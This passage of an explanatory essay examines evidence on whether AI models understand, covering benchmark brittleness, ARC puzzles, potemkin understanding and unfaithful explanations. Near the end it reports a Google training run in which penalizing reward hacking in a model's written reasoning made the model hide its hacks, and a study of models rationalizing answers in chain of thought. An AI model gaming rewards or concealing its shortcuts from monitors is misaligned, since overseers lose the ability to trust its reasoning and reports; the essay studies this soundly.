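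Fragmentation also limits how much we can learn from a test. Freeborn borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis between theories whose parts support one another and "monstrous" theories, which join unrelated claims. If one circuit handles all additions, every correct answer is some evidence that the next will be correct, but if separate pieces handle separate cases, success on one kind of case is weak evidence about another. Freeborn mentions a network that Gary Marcus trained, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It succeeded on other nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones, a failure that no amount of testing on even numbers would have revealed.

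### Is human understanding any less patchy?

Freeborn points out that much human understanding is tacit and piecemeal. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't calculate its path from Newton's laws, and would probably miss it on the Moon. People rely on similar local habits when they walk, play chess or find their way around a town. If fractured understanding didn't count as understanding, people would understand much less than they think.

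This is a good reply to anyone who takes a patchwork as proof that a network understands nothing, but it is less reassuring about robust competence. People know from long experience where other people's habits fail, so they aren't surprised when a good driver struggles at first when driving on the other side of the road. They have much less experience with networks, and the taxi networks failed at detours that would hardly trouble a driver who could find the shortest route across Manhattan.

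People can also sometimes fall back on a more general method. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may still work out 347 × 68 on paper. Memorized answers do no harm as long as the person recognizes when they aren't enough. Similarly, a language model with a bag of heuristics can be reliable at arithmetic if it uses a calculator program whenever the numbers are large. Its robustness then depends partly on how reliably it uses the calculator when it needs to.

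### Can training reduce the fragmentation?

Making a network larger is not always enough. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in both the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight Llama models. Kumar and colleagues warn that fragmentation may persist but become less visible as models grow, because a larger model can cover more cases with separate pieces. This is possible, but fragmentation that no longer shows in behaviour is also less of a threat to competence, at least in the range the tests cover.

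Training data can make a large difference to how well a network handles detours. In the taxi study, the network trained on random walks and the one trained on routes with altered street lengths both had 1.5 billion weights. When each step had a 10% chance of a detour, the random-walk network produced possible routes every time, while the other did so only 3% of the time. The random walks were more varied and about three times as numerous, so the study doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

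Developers can also build some of the right structure into a network. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design, trained it on orbits, and recovered his law of gravitation from it. This works only when someone already knows the relevant structure.

A more general approach is to reward orderly internal organization during training. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network, called a unified factored organizer, to compress and rebuild the main network's activations. They then train the main network both to do its task and to keep its activations easy to rebuild. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so this pushes the network towards them. When they trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, the internal patterns followed the butterfly's shape much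 more closely with this added pressure than without it.

They also tested the method on division on a clock with 97 numbers, where networks show the same delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing as in modular addition. In one run with weight decay but without the organizer, the network learned the training questions within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to master the others. With both weight decay and the organizer, networks typically reached that point in about one-twelfth of the steps. Without weight decay, the organizer could reduce the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures don't include the work of training the organizer.

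Even the order of training can matter. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) trained image networks on pictures of simple shapes with random noise added, starting with a limited range of noise levels and gradually widening it. The networks separated the pictures' underlying features better overall when the range was widened over 32,000 steps than over 8,000 or 64,000.

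Neither of these results yet shows that a more orderly network performs better when conditions change. Sheppard and colleagues leave open what their method would do for large language models. In their division experiment, the ordinary network also learned to answer almost every question, so the organizer's measured advantage was that the network generalized sooner.

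## What do failures on altered or unfamiliar problems show?

People who use AI models can rarely look inside them, so their doubts about a model's understanding often come from seeing it solve one problem and then fail on another that looked just as easy. Mitchell and Krakauer call brittleness a key indicator that AI systems lack understanding. This inference is convincing for BERT because researchers had found the shortcut behind its high score. A failure alone is weaker evidence, since doctors who understand a disease also make mistakes.

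### The argument from brittleness

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare the argument with a tutor's reasoning about a student. The student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect cheating or memorization. Applied to an AI model, the argument has three steps:

1. If a model has a certain ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
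2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

The more surprising a failure would be from a model that has the ability, the more it should lower our confidence that the model has it. If a model with the ability would fail half the time anyway, one failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

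Altered tests have often shown that AI systems relied on shortcuts. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a 2021 column by Melanie Mitchell, describes tests built from Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" is full, or until "it" is empty, and the program must say what "it" refers to. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, little better than guessing. By 2020 GPT-3 was getting nearly 90%, and other models soon matched humans on one set of schemas.

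Some of the sentences were too easy. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster," a model can choose the sports car as the meaning of "it" just because sports cars are usually fast. Researchers therefore collected 44,000 new sentences and used a simple AI program to remove the easy ones. Models did much worse on the remaining sentences, but within two years the best were close to 90% again, compared with 94% for humans. When a later study required models to get both sentences in a pair right, they were again far less accurate than people.

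Scoring sentences in pairs is stricter than scoring them singly. A shortcut that ignores the changed word gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on single sentences and 0% on pairs. But pair scoring doesn't detect every shortcut. A model that links sports cars with "faster" and mail trucks with "slower" gets both sentences right without working out which vehicle passed the other.

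### How an ability can stay hidden

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people who study language models often use the distinction to discount successes but rarely apply it to failures.

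The form of a test can hide an ability. Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better English, and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The probabilities often showed better grammar than the answers did, because answering the question also requires a model to make an explicit judgment about sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar case, in which a model fresh from pre-training may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than a wrong one.

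Test results also depend on the instructions given. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights didn't change, so the early mistake didn't show that it couldn't solve the problem. One process can also interfere with another, as memorized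 answers did with the modular addition network's general method while that method was forming.

An ability that a system has but often fails to use is little help to someone who has to rely on the system. A student who knows the material but panics in every exam has competence in the psychologists' sense, but not robust competence. Similarly, if a medical model can work out the right diagnosis but gives the wrong one whenever a doctor words the question unusually, the failure is strong evidence that the doctor shouldn't rely on the model, even though it shows little about what the model understands.

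### Are the comparisons fair?

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be evidence that a system lacks an ability, but they think critics often draw that conclusion too quickly. Language models used to be notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", which means it doesn't have access to the separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight, which is little evidence about someone's ability to count.

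People also make predictable mistakes on questions they could answer correctly if they took more care. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel in the way models handle an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon then refuses to operate on the boy because he is "my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when the story had been changed so that the mother died. Like the people who answer "two", they may have matched the question to a familiar one too quickly. This error shows that a model didn't read carefully on this occasion, but showing that it can't would take more evidence.

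It is also hard to decide how much to alter a problem. If a tester changes only the names, the model may succeed because it has seen almost the same problem in training. If the tester changes a lot, the new problem may require a different ability. Researchers disagree about whether this happened with a set of letter puzzles. In these puzzles, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ. Language models matched people on puzzles like this, but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly without a program to help. Whether the failures show that models are worse at reasoning by analogy depends partly on whether keeping track of positions is part of that reasoning. But testers can at least check Webb and colleagues' explanation by giving a model a program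 that counts.

Even a well-designed problem can lead to an unfair comparison if testers judge nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability, which Buckner (2021) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* Psychologists once compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees that faced strangers through a plastic screen. Critics made a similar mistake when they mocked image networks for naming objects in meaningless patterns. The networks had to choose a label from a list, whereas people can say that a picture shows nothing. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list too, those people could predict the networks' labels with high accuracy.

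Buckner's argument weakens the claim that networks and people think in fundamentally different ways. It does less to show that networks are reliable, and he deliberately leaves open how well their learning transfers to very different tasks.

### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. They used the templates to make 50 versions of this 100-question test and ran 25 models on them.

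The models' scores varied from test to test, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 percentage points for one small model and about 15 for another. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and longer problems lowered them further. Adding a statement that seemed relevant but wasn't reduced performance by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were instead imitating steps from their training data.

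The variation between tests is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Among 50 such tests, the best and worst scores will typically be about four and a half standard deviations apart, which is 18 points. Occasional slips could therefore account for gaps of 12 and 15 points.

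The lower scores on new versions are better evidence that some models had seen the original questions in training. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, so these results don't support a conclusion about language models in general. The most informative result comes from adding irrelevant statements, because they leave the solution unchanged. Even so, school problems rarely contain information that pupils don't need, and children are also known to use every number they are given, whether or not it makes sense.

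The broad conclusion that models can only imitate the steps of familiar solutions is hard to reconcile with a more recent result. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. This doesn't prove that an irrelevant sentence can no longer mislead a model.

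### Puzzles that take a thousand moves

Several of the same researchers, who worked at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

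2ⁿ − 1 moves

so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 discs take 1,023. The models solved the small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size, even when the prompt explained the method.

A model could know the method and still show this pattern. Suppose it gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chances of solving the two puzzles are

5 discs: 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73

10 discs: 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.00003

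The score collapses although the model is as good at each move as before.

In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen also pointed out that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a short program to print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, they could write one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a retest from July 2025, partly supported both sides. Models could handle solvable river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, so the output limit didn't fully explain their failures.

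Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They asked a language model for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. The combined system made more than a million moves without an error. The original failure is therefore evidence of a limit in a model working alone in one long answer, but not in every system built from such models.

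### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer can be as misleading as a wrong one. In each puzzle in François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a few pairs of coloured grids show a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that there was still a large gap between people and GPT-4 on these puzzles. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it received the grids as text, compared with 73% for people, who saw them as pictures.

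To find out how the models got their answers, Mitchell's group also asked them to state the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* reports that the researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. In the cases they checked, a model's answer followed from its stated rule more than 90% of the time. The table shows the results for models that could also run programs.

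| Model | Correct answers, text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers, pictures | Intended rule stated, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. The text version represented each colour by a number. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often, sort them by number and choose the second smallest. This gives the correct answer, 5, for the row 2, 5, 8, but it also gives 5 for the row 5, 2, 8, where the middle colour is 2. Renumbering the colours could expose this rule.

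When the problems were shown as pictures, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they had trouble working out the grid's size from the image. Someone who looked only at the answers would therefore have overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts in text and underestimated it in pictures.

The comparison with people is less clear. Only about 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, but the researchers couldn't classify another 19%. People gave a right answer with the intended rule on between 54% and 68% of all 480 puzzles, and o3 did so on at most 55%. The researchers also didn't test people on grids made of numbers, where they might have used number tricks too. When a model attempted the same puzzle three times, all three rules fell into the same category only a little over half the time, so a single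 attempt can't show whether a model has a concept.

### Using the same rule again

Newer studies test whether a model can use a rule more than once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the 400 public training puzzles from ARC. As well as solving each puzzle, a model had to do five other things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out
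- say which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new example
- repair an example that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest puzzles, at 63%, but passed all five tests about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 88%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

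Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models did better than such a calculation predicts because puzzles that were easy in one test tended to be easy in the others. Beger and colleagues also ran most models with limited reasoning and didn't measure how often people pass all five tests, so the results don't show how far the models fall short of people. They do show that a correct answer is a poor guide to what else a model can do with a rule, including whether it will follow a rule that it has stated correctly.

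In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) kept the usual task but gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of ConceptARC's three. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with a program and checked them by hand. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tested, got 63% of the grids right. The table compares its results with two simple possibilities. In one, the model either has the rule for a puzzle and gets every grid right, or gets none right. In the other, it has the same 63% chance on every grid.

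| | At least one of ten grids right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rule or lacks it | 63% of puzzles | 63% of puzzles |
| Same chance on every grid | almost 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93% | 23% |

The model's results lie between the two. On most puzzles it solved some grids but not others, perhaps because it had only part of the rule, or had the whole rule but often made mistakes applying it. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the tested models solved all ten grids, so most of the failures were not due to faulty puzzles.

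Performance also depended on the concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right for puzzles about the centre of something, but only 36% for "same or different" and 33% for counting. Too few examples may be part of the problem. A much smaller network, trained only on these puzzles, fully solved 2% of them after seeing three examples of each and 58% after seeing 24.

### What uneven ability means for a single verdict

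By late 2026, AI models could do some things that almost no person can, yet they still failed at others that people had managed. OpenAI (October 2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Epoch AI (October 2026) reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

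One possible reason for the difference is that mathematicians need only one valid proof. A system can make many attempts, and a computer can check them and discard the failures. AI training experiments are slower and more expensive, and their results can be hard to interpret. Qwen3.5-27B's results show the same contrast. The relevant figure is closer to 93% for someone who needs only one right answer and can recognize it, but 23% for a doctor who needs every answer to be right.

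Asking whether "AI understands" would hide these differences. With people, we can often infer one ability from another, because someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly count coloured shapes, but this inference is much less safe for a model. Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing the system or the target until the claim fits the evidence. For example, one might say that a particular model, given a program that checks proofs, understands a particular branch of analysis. This claim could still be true if the model failed at designing experiments, and it would give no reason to trust the model's experiments.

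### When a failure or a success should count

A failure on an altered problem counts against the claim that a system understands a particular target to the extent that these conditions hold:

- The problem has a solution, and the marking is correct. Some of the river puzzles failed this test.
- Solving it depends on the target and on little else. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is poor evidence about arithmetic.
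- The system still fails when it has a clearer format, more time to reason, or the instructions and examples that people would get.
- The errors are the ones that a specific shortcut would produce, as when a model picks the wrong colour because of how someone numbered the colours.
- The failure recurs over many attempts, and people who understand the target rarely make the same mistake under the same conditions.

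The failure counts only against the system tested. GPT-4's results on ConceptARC were out of date within two years.

A success counts in favour of understanding to the extent that a system without it would probably have failed:

- The problem, and any close variant of it, was absent from the training data.
- The likely shortcuts would have given a different answer.
- The system succeeds on nearly all of a varied set of cases, chosen before anyone saw its answers.
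- It can use the same principle in other ways, for instance to find the mistake in a faulty example or to work backwards from a result.

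## Do the usual signs of understanding work when the system is an AI?

A person who can explain a subject well usually had to understand it first, and Queloz and Beckmann rely on this when they treat explanation and the other four signs as evidence. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human-written explanations, including textbooks, lecture notes and sample exam answers, so it might be able to produce a good explanation without understanding the subject.

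The same kind of calculation that separated robust doctors from brittle ones shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of a group of students understand a concept, and a tester asks each of them to define it. If 95% of those who understand it define it correctly, and only 5% of the others do, a correct definition raises the probability that a student understands it from 50% to 95%.

Now suppose the tester asks a group of AI models instead, and 80% of those that don't understand the concept can define it anyway. The probability is then

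(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The AI's definitions may be as good as the students', but the tester has learned almost nothing from them. A wrong definition would still be informative, since it would lower the probability from 50% to 20%.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often this happens. They took the name from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In their first example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and says so when asked.

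Mancoridis and colleagues start by asking why short exams work for people. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a proposed definition or example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People tend to go wrong in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the middle line should have 7, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions S that no person with a wrong interpretation would get entirely right. If H is the set of interpretations that people might have, then for every f in H,

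if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

This guarantee covers only interpretations in H. If a model misunderstands a concept in a way no person would, it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

To look for it, they chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used definitions as keystones, and the seven models they tested defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then gave each model three tasks that used the concepts it had defined correctly:

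- classification: say whether something is an example of the concept
- generation: make up an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which particular players have a dominant strategy
- editing: change or complete an example, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku

They also measured incoherence by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking the same model in a separate conversation whether its output was an example.

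| Model | Wrong classifications | Failed generations | Failed edits | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

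These are plain error rates. The published figures for classification and incoherence are twice as high because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that 1 means no better than guessing, which gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. But the published overall rate of 0.55 for classification appears next to unscaled rates of 0.40 for generation and editing, so a reader could easily conclude that the models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they actually misclassified 27.5%.

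Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect conflicting ideas of the same concept as well as mistaken ones. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were inconsistent almost a third of the time. It fits DeepSeek-R1 much less well, because its answers were hardly ever inconsistent but it failed about half of the edits. It may have had stable misconceptions, or the edits may have been hard for other reasons. Some of the marking was also open to dispute. For psychological biases, the models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases the posts showed.

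A second, automated test began with questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade answers to them, including some it had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of the time, its grade didn't match whether it had meant the answer to be correct. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, since the test misses mistakes that a model repeats when grading. But they also count every careless slip as a misunderstanding, which raises the figure.

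The assumption about people is a larger problem, because students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, like the presidential candidate with his paragraph on greenhouse gases. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to a group of people. They concede that asking for one definition may not be enough, and that a student who can state the quadratic formula should also have to use it a few times. When they required some correct classifications as well as the definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

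So the study doesn't establish that the models' misunderstandings are unlike any person's. It does show that a correct definition was nearly useless for telling these models' good cases from their bad ones. Call the probability that a model understands a concept P(U), and the probability that it defines the concept correctly P(D). By Bayes' rule,

P(U | D) = P(D | U) × P(U) / P(D) ≤ P(U) / 0.942

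Because nearly every definition was correct, a correct definition can raise the probability that the system understands by at most 6% in relative terms, for example from 50% to about 53%. This holds whatever one takes understanding to be.

### Saying and doing in later models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones are much more capable, but the gap between stating a rule and using it has not disappeared. Beger and colleagues found it in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with puzzles on coloured grids. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of simulated markets in which sellers compete by choosing locations, found it in two smaller models. In that study, GPT-4.1-mini acted correctly in only 1 of 135 cases, although the published percentages imply that it stated the right thing in 37.

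GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, its statements and its actions were each right in 7 of 27 cases, and the study describes the gap between them as closed. But the results seem to imply that both were right in only 3 cases, and that in 4 others the statement was right but the action was wrong.

Comparing average scores can therefore hide the problem. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines a similar gap for stories about people:

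gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

An explicit question might ask where Anna thinks her keys are, and an applied question might ask where she will look for them. The paper notes that a gap near zero between a model's scores on the two types can mean that the model is good at both or bad at both. It can also mean that the model gets the explicit question right for some stories and the applied question right for others. To find out whether a model uses what it says, one has to compare its answers to both questions for each story. Even then, a model might know what Anna believes and still fail to predict what she will do, because applied questions require extra knowledge about the situation.

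### Explanations that don't match the mechanism

An explanation can also be correct about a subject but wrong about how the system reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums.

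*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this is not unique to language models. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants a justification. Neither people nor models can observe the processes that produce their answers. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often gave plausible reasons for their choices that had little to do with how they had made them.

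This is a fair defence of the model's honesty, but it doesn't restore the explanation's value as evidence. A pupil who can describe carrying has almost certainly practised it, so we can expect her to manage seven-digit numbers too. Haiku's description shows it can state the method, and perhaps that it could follow it if it wrote out each step. We can infer very little from the description about the sums Haiku answers immediately.

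An AI system can explain a task well without succeeding at it, or succeed without explaining its success well. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model improve a system step by step and explain each change. In one task, the model adjusted how a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, optimized code for speed. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In one case, the model predicted that code would run faster because the processor would find more of its data in fast memory. The code did run slightly faster, but the processor found its data there no more often than before.

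The second task was to choose training settings for a neural network, where the measurements are easier to see. Here 90% of the explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of the changes helped. In one case, the model correctly identified that a new setting had made training unstable, then chose a remedy that increased the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17. Doctors can also diagnose a problem correctly and choose the wrong treatment. The study covers only two tasks, and an explanation could count as correct because a measurement happened to move the right way. But in the compiler task, at least 31% of the changes worked even though the measurements didn't support the explanation, so a user who judged the model's understanding of compilers by its successes would have been misled.

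### Can one read the model's reasoning instead?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like better evidence of understanding than an explanation given afterwards, because the written steps can help produce the answer. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that writing out the steps improves results, but that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model.

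*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tests whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. For example, it asks whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and then whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. If a model answers yes both times and gives a sensible argument for each answer, it has probably fitted at least one of the arguments to an answer it was already inclined to give. The rate of such rationalizations was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Written reasoning can therefore be a fairly good guide in some models and a poor one in others.

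Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

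Judged by the reasoning alone, the problem would seem to have more than halved, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. These features are an indirect measure, so the model may not have taken more shortcuts, but there is no sign that it took fewer. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

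The same thing could happen to explanations in general. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. If developers reward the explanations that people prefer, models will learn to give lovely ones. Those explanations will also be likely only to the extent that raters can tell the difference.

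### What people infer from a few good answers

Users usually try a model on a few questions, rather than formally testing its understanding, and decide from the answers what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another, and could revise their estimate.

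The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected of the other. When people did change their expectations, the changes followed regular patterns, and BERT, an older language model, could learn to predict them better than larger models could.

These expectations affect how well a model does in practice, because they determine what people ask it to do. The accuracy a user gets from a model f is

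Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. A benchmark's questions are fixed in advance, but a user chooses questions after seeing what the model can do.

A more capable model can therefore give its users more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user of the first model soon discovers its limits, sticks to arithmetic and gets only right answers. A user of the second sees it solve an advanced problem and assumes it can solve all the easier ones. If this user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

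The results showed something like this. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. But when the consequences were serious, the largest models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. Participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models in 2024, and people who have used AI every day since then may have learned to expect something else. Still, the user in the calculus example reasons about the AI as one sensibly would about a person.

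### How much each sign still tells us

Explanation has probably lost the most value as a sign of understanding. General accounts of familiar topics are the most common kind in training data, and the potemkin results suggest that nearly every model can supply them. An explanation of a new and particular case, such as why this engine overheats only when towing a trailer uphill, is harder to copy from elsewhere. Even a copied explanation can be worth learning from. A pupil could learn to carry from Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of addition, just as she could from a textbook, although Haiku did the sum another way. Deciding which model to trust may therefore be quite different from deciding which to learn from.

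Accurate prediction is a more reliable sign of understanding, provided that the outcome wasn't known when developers trained the model, because then the model can't have copied the answer. Success is good evidence that the model will predict similar things well, but only weak evidence of broader competence. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly hadn't learned Newton's law of gravitation, and its success didn't extend to other kinds of question.

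It is difficult to know which cases are hard for a model, since a model that solves an advanced problem may still fail at elementary ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, leading models in the spring of 2026, scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that people can learn by playing. So when a model solves a case that is hard for people, we learn mainly that it can solve that case. A case is more useful if it is hard to solve with whatever shortcut the model might be using, as the hollow frame was with the density rule, even if people find it easy.

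What-if questions remain useful if they are new to the model. Repair manuals describe what happens when a thermostat sticks open, so a model can answer that question from memory. Its training data is less likely to cover a thermostat that sticks open in a car whose fan is wired to run backwards. A tester can invent many such combinations and choose ones where the familiar answer would be wrong. Having the model act on its answer also helps, since models sometimes state the right consequence and then act inconsistently with it.

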